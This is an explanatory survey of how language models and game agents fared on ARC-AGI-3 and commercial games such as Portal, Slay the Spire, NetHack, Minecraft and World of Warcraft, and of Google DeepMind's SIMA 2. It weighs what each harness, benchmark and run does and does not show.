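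A provider adapter contains no advice about puzzle games. In a response that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for this test, but ruled out harnesses with built-in knowledge of it. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

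The adapter seems better for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier and did not have to play from their notes alone. The standard harness tests the narrower skill of writing notes that let a model continue playing after it has lost almost all other memory of the game.

### Writing the rules down

The ARC Prize Foundation reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the spring and found that the models often noticed what a key did without turning it into a general rule. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as *Tetris* or *Frogger*. In one game, Opus solved the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and Opus never recovered. Some of these failures may have come from the harness, since a model that loses its reasoning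 each turn is likely to keep returning to the same questions.

GPT-6 Astra behaved differently. ARC Prize reports that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. For a simplified version of cd82, such a model might look like this invented example:

```
turn: side -> next side clockwise
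dip:  canvas[side] = paint
goal: canvas == picture
```

Suppose the container faces the top and the picture has paint on the right and left. The player can work out the plan from the rules: turn, dip, turn, turn, dip. The player can also check these five actions on paper before pressing a key, and because the score counts only real moves, mistakes caught on paper don't affect it. The three lines of rules are a small forward model. AlphaZero's designers gave it such a model, and Baumgarten's Mario program took one from the game's code, but here the player has to write it from a handful of observations.

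Other systems do something similar with ordinary files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent for the foundation's competition that tests its guesses with short bursts of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The agent used an open model on a single graphics card without internet access, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. *Schema* (2026) builds its agent around program induction, which means inferring a program from examples of its behaviour.

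The competition's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the private games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that competition entries have nine hours on one graphics card, while tests of the leading companies' models have no such limit. The results therefore aren't directly comparable with Astra's, but they show that the ability doesn't depend on one company's hidden software.

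### Fast learning or favourable conditions?

Strong evidence suggests that models can now learn unfamiliar games efficiently. Astra played hidden test games without instructions and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Even with the standard harness, it scored 62.7%, above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester on the easier public games.

Familiarity with similar games could explain part of the result. A company could train a model on thousands of similar grid games, which would prepare it for the sorts of rules in the test games even if it had never seen one. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier tests. While working on one of those tests, Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number although the prompt never mentioned the colours. Making the hidden games unlike the public ones reduces this advantage but can't remove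 it.

The conditions were also favourable. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to chess than *Super Mario Bros.* is, because it is turn-based, offers few kinds of action and has no penalty for slow answers. Its games are also much shorter than a 300-turn game of *Civilization*; people who finished one typically needed about eight minutes. The foundation chose these conditions to test reasoning instead of reflexes or perception. A high score therefore shows that a model can discover rules and goals quickly, but is little evidence of whether it could do so while enemies are moving or when a mistake takes ten hours to show. The top-100 test would require all of these abilities at once.

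Researchers disagree about how far the format removes the difficulty of perception. The foundation argues that seeing the grid isn't the limiting factor, since Opus 4.6 could nearly master a game with the right harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* takes the opposite view in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". Success in one game shows only that perception doesn't make every game impossible. A weaker model may still need many more actions because it has to recognise a shape in 4,096 numbers. Testing Astra on the same games with a running clock or ordinary graphics would show how much of its skill depends on the format.

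Astra was also efficient only by the test's own measure, which leaves out cost. Its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. The human testers were paid less than $20 per game, based on about $130 for a session of roughly nine games plus $5 for each one they solved.

### What the foundation concludes

OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the test. The foundation agreed that Astra had surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency, but according to Constantin it does not claim that Astra is AGI. This is consistent with what Donkers, a member of its staff, told Push to Talk when every model was failing, which was that an unsolved test would show that AGI had not arrived, but solving it would not prove that a model was AGI.

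In the same article, Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, had argued more specifically that AGI did not exist because people could do these puzzles and AI could not. That argument no longer works. But the definition of AGI behind it covers any skill a person can acquire, not just puzzles, and the foundation had said from the start that the gap between people and machines would keep changing.

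Faisal reports that the foundation, in its December results, connected progress on ARC-AGI-3 with recent proofs in mathematics. It thinks both depend on finding a goal, exploring, remembering and planning. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will target what it calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

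## Portal, Slay the Spire and Minecraft: general models in commercial games

Language models finished several commercial games in 2025 and 2026, although most commercial games take far longer to finish than the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3. Each run had its own harness, and some harnesses left far more of the game to the model than others.

### Pokémon in 2025

*Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue* are two nearly identical role-playing games from the 1990s. The player explores towns and caves, catches creatures, trains them to fight and must beat eight gym leaders before the final contest. Battles are turn-based and the game waits for the player almost everywhere, so a model is not penalized for responding slowly.

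In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at *Pokémon Red*. The harness supplied screenshots, some facts from the game's memory and a place to keep notes. Claude could also name a spot on the screen and have the software walk the player character there. Claude beat three gym leaders but wandered for days in one cave.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* that May, in a project by Joel Zhang, an independent engineer. The first run took about 813 hours and a second about 406. Zhang was still changing the harness during the first run, so only the second shows what the model could do with a fixed one. The harness read the game's memory and gave the model a text map of the ground it had explored. Gemini could also pass route-finding problems and boulder-pushing puzzles to separate copies of itself that had special instructions for each.

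The map helped Gemini a great deal because the screen shows only 10 by 9 tiles. A player in a cave normally has to remember the corridors that have scrolled out of view, but Gemini could look them up. Claude had no such map, so its failure and Gemini's success do not show which model was better.

### Portal: a 3D puzzle with the clock stopped

*Portal*, which Valve released in 2007, gives the player a device that opens two linked doorways on flat surfaces. Whatever enters one doorway leaves the other at the same speed. Suppose the player needs to cross a wide pit. Falling 10 metres into a doorway in the floor gives a speed, under ordinary gravity, of

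√(2 × 9.8 × 10) = 14 metres per second.

If the other doorway is in a wall 5 metres above the ground, the player shoots out of it sideways, stays in the air for about a second and lands 14 metres away. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to see from a flat picture that the room contains a deep enough drop and a suitable wall, and to open both doorways before jumping.

In September 2026 an AI enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play through *Portal*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the model received screenshots and its character's position. The game stayed paused while the model chose a sequence of inputs, then ran while the software carried them out. Astra finished the game after 3,336 tool calls. The run would have cost $571.18 at list price, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it.

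The full recordings last about 24 hours, or about two hours without the pauses, so the game was paused for most of the run. An average call took 26 seconds, cost 17 cents and produced about two seconds of play.

Pausing the game did not remove timing altogether. Once the game resumed, the model could not correct a sequence of actions until it ended, so it had to judge in advance how long to walk or when to jump. *Orak* had paused the game in the same way a year earlier, and its models could not judge the curve of Mario's jumps.

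The position data also helped. A screenshot does not give distances, and a model may not detect that its character has hit a wall and stopped moving. Unchanged coordinates make this clear. In *VideoGameBench*, models without such data kept pressing "down" regardless of where their character stood.

Every copy of *Portal* has the same rooms, and people have published solutions to them since 2007. Astra may have known many of these solutions, though it still had to recognise each room and carry out the solution. CozyBlaze said that nobody should treat the run as a benchmark. The single playthrough shows that a general model can get through a full 3D game when it has time to think, but not how often it would succeed.

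### Slay the Spire: planning around an unknown draw

Epoch AI, a research group, built SpireClimb, a benchmark on the single-player card game *Slay the Spire* and its sequel, which appeared in March 2026. The benchmark uses many attempts, so it can give a success rate. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) describes a game in which the player draws a hand of cards in each fight and spends limited energy to play them. Between fights, the player chooses a path on a branching map and picks new cards for the deck. A player who dies has to start again.

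In Slay the Spire, the player knows which cards are in the deck but not the order in which they will appear. The Ironclad character starts with ten cards, including a single strong attack called Bash, and draws five cards a turn. The chance that Bash is in the first hand is 5/10, or one half. If the player adds five more cards, the chance falls to 5/15, or one third. Adding even a good card therefore makes every other card turn up less often.

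The uncertainty in *Slay the Spire* is more like that of the dice in backgammon than that of *StarCraft* or Stratego, where an opponent hides a plan, so the player has no need to bluff. But a card chosen in the first few minutes may decide a fight near the end of the run, and the player chooses it without knowing which cards the game will offer later.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports the results that Epoch AI had published by October. The models had to play by clicking on the screen, for long stretches and without help. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the easiest setting. At the hardest, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. Only a few months earlier, leading models could barely beat the game, as *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) notes.

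The fall from 98% to 17% looks like a collapse, but a run multiplies small risks. If a run consisted of 20 equally dangerous fights, a model that wins 98% of runs would survive each fight with a probability of

0.98^(1/20) ≈ 0.999.

A win rate of 17% corresponds to a 0.915 chance of surviving each fight, and the 85% that Epoch AI estimates for top human players at the hardest setting corresponds to 0.992. In this simple model, Astra would have to cut its risk of dying in each fight from about 8.5% to 0.8% to match the best people. Because it already survives more than nine fights out of ten, much of the remaining gap is in consistency.

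Average players do far worse than top players. *The Neowsletter* (2026), from the developer Mega Crit, puts the average win rate in the original game at 9% on the easiest setting and 3% on the hardest. Astra beats both by a wide margin. In the sequel, the averages are nearly the same, at 16% on the easiest setting and 17% on the hardest, probably because beginners play on the easiest setting, while players have to win repeatedly to unlock the hardest. The 9% is therefore a low standard because it includes many people's first attempts.

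Epoch AI used the sequel to check how much the models relied on existing writing about the original, which is nearly ten years old. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, while top human players win about 95%. Mantell and Stewart infer that the scores on the original did not come solely from prior knowledge, which is reasonable because a model that only repeated old advice would have done badly with new cards. But the comparison cannot show how much that knowledge helped, because the sequel's hardest setting is also easier than the original's. In the sequel, Astra came closer to the best players in win rate (37% of theirs, up from 20% in the original) but fell further behind in loss rate (13 times theirs, up from about five and a half times).

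### Specialist programs at the same game

Programs built for the game do much better. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f describes an engine that learned the original game using methods like AlphaZero's. It began with almost no knowledge of the rules and played about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer. It then won 90 of 100 games with the Ironclad at the hardest setting. With only 100 games, its true win rate could be from about 83% to 94%, so the result does not establish that it plays better than the best people.

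The engine needed a simulator of the game, and it examined 262,000 positions before each move. It did not know the random numbers that determine future draws, so it had to plan for unknown draws as a person would. In *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル*, Kaneko (2026) interviews Junpei Komiyama, one of the researchers behind AlphaDefect, a program that wins 80% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting.

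| Win rate | Original, easiest | Original, hardest | Sequel, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 17% | 35% |
| Average player | 9% | 3% | 17% |
| Top human players | – | 85% | 95% |
| Specialist program | – | 90% (Amber Eye) | 80% (AlphaDefect) |

The table compares different kinds of ability. Amber Eye plays one game very well after more practice than a person could get in many lifetimes. Astra plays it worse, but the same model also finished *Portal*. For a test of general ability, how well a player does with little practice matters more, and by that standard Astra's 35% in a game a few months old is more impressive.

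### A harness that the model wrote

People designed the harnesses for *Pokémon* and *Portal*, but the model designed its own for *NetHack*, a free dungeon game that displays its world as text. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) recounts that he had earlier spent months working on a harness himself. In January he believed that a language model would need a carefully handmade interface to win. By September he had left the design to GPT-6 Astra and had neither written nor read any of the code.

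Astra played through a terminal on a public server. Its software automated tedious jobs and let it give several commands at once. The model kept its notes in files instead of one very long conversation, and could consult the game's source code. It won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns.

*NetHack* has no time pressure, but it punishes mistakes more severely than *Portal* does because death is permanent. Kenny considers it a good test because a model can explain a danger perfectly and then fail to act on the explanation. Access to the source code removes most of the need to discover the rules, but it does not remove that difficulty.

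A harness of this kind is harder to classify as outside help. An engineer who writes a route-finder has solved part of the game for the model, whereas a route-finder that the model writes during the task is the model's own work. The test then measures programming as well as play. In StarSkirmish, the extreme case, the model wrote the entire game-playing program.

### 141 hours of Minecraft

In *Minecraft*, the player starts with bare hands in a randomly generated world of cubic blocks and gathers wood, stone and ore to make better tools. The player doesn't have to pursue any particular goal, but can finish the game by defeating the Ender Dragon. To reach the dragon, the player has to collect rare materials in a dangerous region called the Nether and find a hidden portal.

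Vals AI, which evaluates models, gave GPT-6 Astra 141 hours in this world. The model used ordinary computer controls, without a library of ready-made game commands. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, it got further than any earlier AI system and collected valuable items for the last stage of the game.

Astra put these items in a chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes when it gets close, destroyed the chest and the bed that marked where Astra's character would return after death. Astra discovered the loss only later, and then spent several hours growing potatoes.

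A player who has lost everything needs food before going back underground, and potatoes are a safe source. Several hours of farming is much more than that requires, however, so the model had probably stopped working towards the larger goal. Tom's Hardware calls the farming a "distinctly human lapse in motivation", but the behaviour does not support so strong a reading, because a model that keeps repeating its most recent successful routine would behave the same way.

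The loss came from a failure to plan as well as a failure to recover. Chests are easy to make, and if each of two chests, far apart, had a 10% chance of being destroyed, storing half the items in each would cut the chance of losing everything from 10% to 1%. A player has to think of this before anything goes wrong, just as a *Civilization* player has to build defences before an army appears.

### Four agents and 2,783 programs

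A month later, a team of models finished *Minecraft* in a very different way. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind put four copies of the model into a new world on "Easy" difficulty. The researchers gave them only the goal of defeating the dragon, with no assigned roles or strategy.

The agents controlled their characters by writing short programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for *Minecraft* bots. A program might tell the character to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron within 16 blocks. When the program ended, the agent read a text report of the result and wrote the next program. The agents never saw images of the world. The library could plan a walking route, but the agents had to decide what to do in the game.

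The game server kept running while the agents thought, apart from about 20 minutes of restarts after failures. On average, each agent started a new program every 2.3 minutes and had one running only 40% of the time, which left its character without new instructions for nearly a minute and a half between programs. These delays were often fatal, as they would be in *Super Mario Bros.*

The agents coped partly by putting fast reactions into code. One of their helper functions ran in the background and kept a character afloat in water. They also coped because death is a minor setback in *Minecraft*. A character who dies comes back, usually at its bed, and has a few minutes to collect what it dropped. The four agents died 605 times in all, or about once every 11 minutes each. Some deaths were deliberate, because jumping into the void was a quick way to return home.

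The run took 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents reached the Nether in less than two hours, and by then they had iron tools and diamonds. Getting the materials for the final portal took longer. The team needed ender pearls, which come from Endermen, monsters that attack anyone who looks at them. Three of the agents built shelters with a ceiling two blocks high, which Endermen could not enter because they are almost three blocks tall.

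To find the portal, one agent used geometry. A player who throws an object called an Eye of Ender can watch it fly towards the nearest stronghold, the underground building that contains the portal. One throw gives only a direction, so the agent made two throws from different places and calculated where the lines met. If a throw from point *P* flies in direction *u*, every point on its line has the form *P* + *t* × *u*, where *t* is the distance from *P*. The two lines meet where

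*P*₁ + *t*₁*u*₁ = *P*₂ + *t*₂*u*₂.

The first throw started at (17.5, −164.5) and flew in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The line of the second throw crossed the line of the first at (432, −1376), 1,280 blocks from the first throw's starting point. The portal room was at (463, −1406), 43 blocks from this estimate. The agent's program recorded the thrown object's exact position every 50 milliseconds, whereas a person would judge its direction by eye.

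The portal was open halfway through the run, and the team then spent nearly 14 hours on the final fight. The dragon kept returning to full health. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that ten crystals on tall pillars were healing it, and worked out how to climb the pillars on stacks of dirt. The team destroyed all ten in under five hours and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

The role of the crystals is one of the best-known facts about this fight, and Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini knew a lot about the game from its training. But the agents took almost eight hours after opening the portal to use this fact. Walkthroughs in the training data don't guarantee good play, and they also make the run weak evidence of how well the agents would learn an unfamiliar game.

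### How much did teamwork and code contribute?

The agents cooperated much like a good human team. Ten minutes into the run, one proposed a division of labour and another suggested a different plan. They settled into roles and kept shared notes. When one agent found a fault in the crafting commands, it warned the others, and all four adopted the fix, which appears in 655 of their programs. They also corrected false reports. One second after burning to death, an agent announced that it was returning with valuable materials, and a teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes.

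Teammates rescued the run at least once. An agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender that open the portal. The drowned agent and a teammate each sent the exact location to a third agent, who collected the eyes two and a half minutes before they would have disappeared. In the Vals AI run, Astra had nobody to help and lost its items for good. The difference between the two runs can't be attributed to teamwork alone, because the model, the controls and possibly the difficulty also differed.

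The programming interface probably mattered more. Mineflayer reports which blocks and creatures are nearby, including ore behind solid rock that no human player could see. It also revealed the number of the dragon's current phase of behaviour, which the agents used to make a rule about when to approach it. The interface removed the need for visual perception and exposed much of the hidden information. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

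They describe the run as the first complete playthrough by autonomous agents that relied only on the standard library. The condition is necessary because two hobby projects had already reported killing the dragon. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent used 37 ready-made *Minecraft* tools and won on 15 September, at a higher difficulty. In the other, Malde combined a planner with a model that selects actions, in a world with a fixed layout and no ordinary hostile monsters. The first of these wins came a day before Tom's Hardware reported that Astra had got further than any other AI system, so Astra's record holds only among systems that use ordinary controls.

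The agents also had a web search tool. None of their game programs used the internet, and no web source appears in their chat or in the report of a fifth agent that monitored the run. This is good evidence that they did not look up a guide, but it is indirect, because they could have searched the web outside a game program.

The four agents cost about $520 up to the win at introductory prices, or $1,040 at the standard rate. They won in about 27 hours, less than the median of 45 hours people take to finish the main part of *Minecraft*, but they used 109 player-hours in total and did not have to learn the game from nothing. The researchers report only one run, their first attempt. It shows that the team can win, but estimating a success rate like SpireClimb's would require many more runs.

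### Playing beside an expert

KradleBench, which appeared in November 2026, makes a more direct comparison by having models play in real time beside an expert human in the same game. The human leads in combat but not overall.

We would expect delay to produce this split. An answer that arrives three seconds late can miss a moving enemy, while a late decision about what to build only delays construction by three seconds. The overall result is harder to interpret because it depends on how much combat counts. Suppose a person scores 90 in combat and 60 in everything else, and a model scores 50 and 75. The model leads overall only if combat makes up less than about 27% of the total. A single expert is also a narrow standard, since another might have different strengths.

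### World of Warcraft without the picture

*World of Warcraft* is an online game in which thousands of people share a world, complete quests and fight monsters. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra cleared the starting zone for orcs, one of the game's races, in 40 minutes without dying. The model used agent-wow, an open-source program, on a private server.

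Astra never looked at the game. It read the messages that the server sends over the network, which normally tell a player's computer what to draw. A person who wants to fight a boar has to find it on the screen, recognise it and estimate how far away it is. The network data contains the boar's identity and position as numbers. If the character is at (100, 40) and the boar is at (112, 45), the distance is

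√(12² + 5²) = 13.

The harness reduced a difficult perception problem to one line of arithmetic. It also gave the model database files with information about the quests. A new player has to read a quest and explore to find out where the monsters live, but the files can supply such facts directly, so the harness reduced the need for exploration as well as vision.

Astra still had to interpret unfamiliar data, put tasks in a sensible order and keep its character alive in a world that does not pause. But designers make a starting zone easy so that beginners can learn the controls, and 40 minutes is very short in a game that people play for years, so the absence of deaths is modest evidence of skill. A person would probably find the zone much harder if they played from the same network messages instead of a picture, so the interface suits a computer as well as a picture suits a person.

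### Matching the runs to the demands

Every run that relied on the screen and finished a game had unlimited time to think, while the successful real-time runs received the game state as data. Vals AI's *Minecraft* run came closest to combining ordinary controls with a very long task, but it stalled. Most of these games are old enough that the models could have read about them at length, so the table doesn't show how well models learn unknown rules. Only the sequel to *Slay the Spire* tested that to any real extent.

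| Run | Demands it tested | Demands it removed or reduced |
|---|---|---|
| *Pokémon Blue*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long-term planning, keeping track of goals | Time pressure, reading the map, remembering explored ground |
| *Portal*, GPT-6 Astra | Seeing in three dimensions, spatial planning, judging movements in advance | Time pressure, estimating the character's position |
| *Slay the Spire*, SpireClimb | Planning under chance, consistency, operating the screen | Time pressure, which the game itself lacks |
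| *NetHack*, GPT-6 Astra | Long-term planning with one life, building tools | Time pressure, visual perception, discovering the rules |
| *Minecraft*, GPT-6 Astra (Vals AI) | Ordinary controls, long-term planning, recovery from a loss | None of the perception |
| *Minecraft*, four Gemini 4 Argon agents | Long-term planning, programming, teamwork, a live world | Visual perception, much of the hidden information, finding routes |
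| *World of Warcraft*, GPT-6 Astra | Ordering tasks, acting in a live world | Visual perception, much of the exploration |

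## SIMA 2: one agent trained across many 3D games

Most of the models in the previous section played each game through a harness built for that game. Another approach to general play is to train a single agent on many games through the interface they already share, where the agent receives screen images and responds with key presses and mouse movements. Google DeepMind has taken this approach since 2024 with SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent).

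Unlike AlphaStar, which was tied to *StarCraft II*, an agent that works from the screen can at least try any computer game. What it learns in one game may also help in the next, since many 3D games use the same keys for walking and similar menus for tools. But the agent has to work out what is around it from the image alone, without coordinates or a list of nearby monsters.

### The first SIMA

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) introduced the first SIMA, an agent that follows free-form instructions in 3D worlds. It learned from recordings of people playing. According to Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), it performed tasks that take up to about ten seconds, such as "climb the ladder" or "open the map". *One Agent, Many Environments* reports that in *No Man's Sky*, a space exploration game, SIMA completed 34% of its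 tasks, while the people whose play supplied the training data completed 60%.

To find out whether variety helped, Google DeepMind also trained specialists on one game each. The agent trained on all nine games did about 1.65 times as well as the specialists. An agent that had not trained on the test game reached about 90% of the specialist's level on average. Skill evidently carried over between games, although the specialists were not strong players. An agent without any language training or instructions reached a little over 30% of the specialists' level, because it tended to do something sensible but irrelevant, such as gathering resources.

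### How SIMA 2 learned

SIMA 2 followed in November 2025. The agent is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025). Gemini Pro reasons better, but the team needed a model that could respond quickly in games that run in real time.

The agent receives video frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels and writes text, which software converts into mouse movements and presses of up to 96 keys. To follow the instruction "chop the tree", it might turn left, hold the forward key briefly, look at the new frames, and click once the tree is within reach.

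Most of the training data came from people. Some played freely, then watched the recordings and described what they had been doing. These descriptions may not match what the players intended, so the team also had people work in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The team then cut the recordings into short pieces with one instruction each, and trained the model to produce the player's actions.

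These recordings contain no reasoning or conversation with a user, so the team used Gemini Pro to write thoughts and replies that fitted the actions in a small number of good examples. The team also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data so that the model would keep its general knowledge. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a saved starting point, an instruction and a way to check success.

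Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments, and Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. A model can know what an axe is for without knowing how far to move the mouse to use it. However, these were 2025 models, and GPT-6 Astra later got a long way into *Minecraft* with ordinary computer controls, so general models may now need such training less.

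The training also made the model worse at some tasks outside games. SIMA 2 scored about 8% lower than the original Flash-Lite on a coding test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team calls the loss minor, but that seems to understate the drop in science, where a score of 60 would fall to about 48.

### Success rates

Each test task starts from a saved game and has a time limit, sometimes only three seconds. The tasks cover eight kinds of skill: interaction, navigation, menus, tools, construction, handling objects, gathering resources and combat. In some games, software detects success from text on the screen. For tasks that software cannot judge, five people rate a video of each attempt. Some tasks also require the agent to stop acting once it has finished, which tests whether it can detect that it has succeeded.

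| Games | First SIMA | SIMA 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 31% | 65% | 71% (experienced players) |
| *ASKA* (held out) | Only the most basic tasks | Over 10 points above the first SIMA | 32% (first attempt, 25 tasks) |
| *Minecraft* tasks (held out) | 2 of 50 task types | 26 of 50 task types, over 10 points above the first SIMA | 19% (first attempt, 16 tasks) |

The averages for the training games come from SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). By these figures, SIMA 2 closed 34 of the 40 percentage points between the first SIMA and people. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind retested the first SIMA on a larger and much harder set of tasks, so its 31% is not comparable with its earlier scores.

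The human rate partly reflects the time limits, as even experienced players often ran out of time because of slow connections, brief inattention or fiddly controls. The SIMA Team measured people both with and without the limits, and SiliconANGLE does not specify whether its 71% figure includes them. SIMA 2 came close to people in interaction and handling objects, but was weaker at gathering resources and fighting. Hunting a deer in the Viking game *Valheim*, for example, usually means crouching, approaching from downwind and striking quickly, or else chasing the animal.

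*ASKA*, another Viking survival game, became available only in June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably included little about it. By contrast, Gemini had learned *Minecraft*'s vocabulary and appearance from other sources, although SIMA 2 had not trained on the game.

Completing 26 of the 50 *Minecraft* task types does not mean a success rate of 52%. Each type had 15 starting points. If the agent tried each once and had only a 5% chance every time, it would still succeed at least once with a probability of

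1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

The SIMA Team suggests that SIMA 2's first attempts in an unfamiliar game are approaching those of a person. It warns against reading too much into the comparison, because people more often ran out of time while the agent more often explored badly. The team had to use first attempts because people learned the mechanics within two or three tasks, so a person who starts at 32% can be much better a few minutes later.

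### Chopping a tree and finishing a game

These success rates measure whether an agent can carry out an instruction. A player who wants to finish a survival game must also work out that they need wood, remember what it is for, notice when the plan has failed and choose what to do next. In the SIMA tests, most of those decisions come from a person or a prepared list.

The success rates cannot simply be multiplied to predict longer play. If a goal requires ten instructions in a row and each succeeds 65% of the time, all ten succeed in only 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3% of attempts. By the same calculation, experienced people would manage only about 3%, yet people finish games all the time. They can do so because they notice a failure and try again. With up to three independent tries per step, the chance of completing each step rises to

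1 − 0.35³ ≈ 96%,

and the chance of completing all ten rises to about 65%. This works only if the agent can tell that a step has failed. The SIMA Team lists checking goals during long tasks among SIMA 2's weaknesses, together with a short memory, which it limited to keep the agent fast.

The longest demonstration in a held-out game was in *The Gunk*, a story-driven adventure in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction tool. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person telling it what to do throughout. It worked out from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen that it had to hold down a mouse button to use the tool, which is good evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar mechanic. Because of the person's help, the run is not evidence that it could have got through the story without instructions.

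The SIMA Team also tried having a second model give the instructions. Gemini Pro processed the recent video at intervals, kept a written summary and gave SIMA 2 its next instruction. Together they built a campfire from a diagram of the steps. The team reports examples but no success rates. The arrangement resembles the pairing of GPT-6.1-sol and Jev in *Super Mario Bros.*, except that here the slower model, Gemini Pro, can intervene during play.

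### Practice without demonstrations

SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks that seem achievable from the current position, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts.

The team first tested this with a fixed set of tasks in *ASKA*. SIMA 2 passed fewer than a quarter of them at the start and all of them after several rounds, when its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game. But the model that scored its attempts had also supplied the training signal, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what that model scores highly.

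Progress in the game is better evidence. After practising tasks that Gemini chose, SIMA 2 got much further through *ASKA*'s sequence of tools and buildings than before, and built a shelter within an hour. A person again gave the instructions. In another experiment, SIMA 2 practised in city scenes made by Genie 3, Google DeepMind's world generator, and then improved on most tasks in natural landscapes where it had not practised.

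### Game-TARS and NitroGen

Game-TARS, from ByteDance, and NitroGen, from NVIDIA and several universities, were trained on far more games than SIMA 2. All three agents in the table work from screen images.

| | SIMA 2 | Game-TARS | NitroGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training play | 10 environments | Over 20,000 hours, about 500 games | 40,000 hours, over 1,000 games |
| Controls | Keyboard and mouse | Keyboard and mouse | Gamepad |
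| Instructions in language | Yes | Yes | No |
| Held-out test | Short tasks in *ASKA* and *Minecraft* | Browser games, *Doom* and a 3D simulator | Two games, after extra training on each |

*Game-TARS* (2025) describes how the team dealt with a problem in learning from recordings. In more than 90% of steps, a player simply continues the previous action, so a model can predict most steps correctly by copying. The team therefore gave the *k*-th identical step in a row a weight of

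(1/2)^(*k* − 1).

If the player holds the forward key for five steps, the fifth is given one-sixteenth weight. Overall accuracy fell from 59% to 47%, but accuracy on steps that did not repeat the last action rose from 12% to 39%, and the agent won more fights. During training, the team also randomly changed which key did what, so that the model had to read the controls instead of defaulting to W.

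The best evidence that training on many games improves performance in one comes from *Minecraft*. Adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised the agent's success rate there from 42% to 65%. With non-game data added as well, it reached 72% on tasks of exploring and handling objects, 55% on crafting menus and 66% in combat. However, *Minecraft* was among the training games, so these results don't show how the agent performs in an unfamiliar game.

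The results on unseen games are less clear. Game-TARS came close to first-time human players across four browser games and beat them in two. But *Game-TARS* compares the best of at least five runs with the best score among a few newcomers. An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, so its best run is weak evidence of how it usually plays. The browser games also paused while the model chose its actions.

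Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, found an inexpensive source of demonstrations in public videos where players show a small on-screen gamepad that lights up as they press buttons. Software identifies the players' inputs from the picture, with 96% accuracy for buttons, and the team then hides the gamepad so that the agent can't copy from it. NitroGen takes a single frame as input and produces the next 16 actions while the game is frozen. Adding earlier frames, which would show movement, did not improve its play.

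The held-out test measured how much this training helps an agent learn a new game. The team trained NitroGen with one game left out, then trained it on a limited amount of play from that game and compared it with an identical model trained only on that play. NitroGen's success rate was on average 10% higher in a dungeon game seen from above and 25% higher in a 3D action game. With 30 hours of play from the action game, the advantage was 52% in combat but only 5% in tasks specific to that game. These gains are relative, so a 52% improvement could mean a rise in success rate from 40% to about 61%. Magne and colleagues acknowledge that NitroGen only reacts and cannot plan far ahead.

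### Why EVE Online

Google DeepMind's next project concerns abilities that short instructions do not require. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) describes a research partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind *EVE Online*. Since 2003, thousands of people have traded, formed alliances and fought wars in the game's single shared universe, which spans thousands of star systems.

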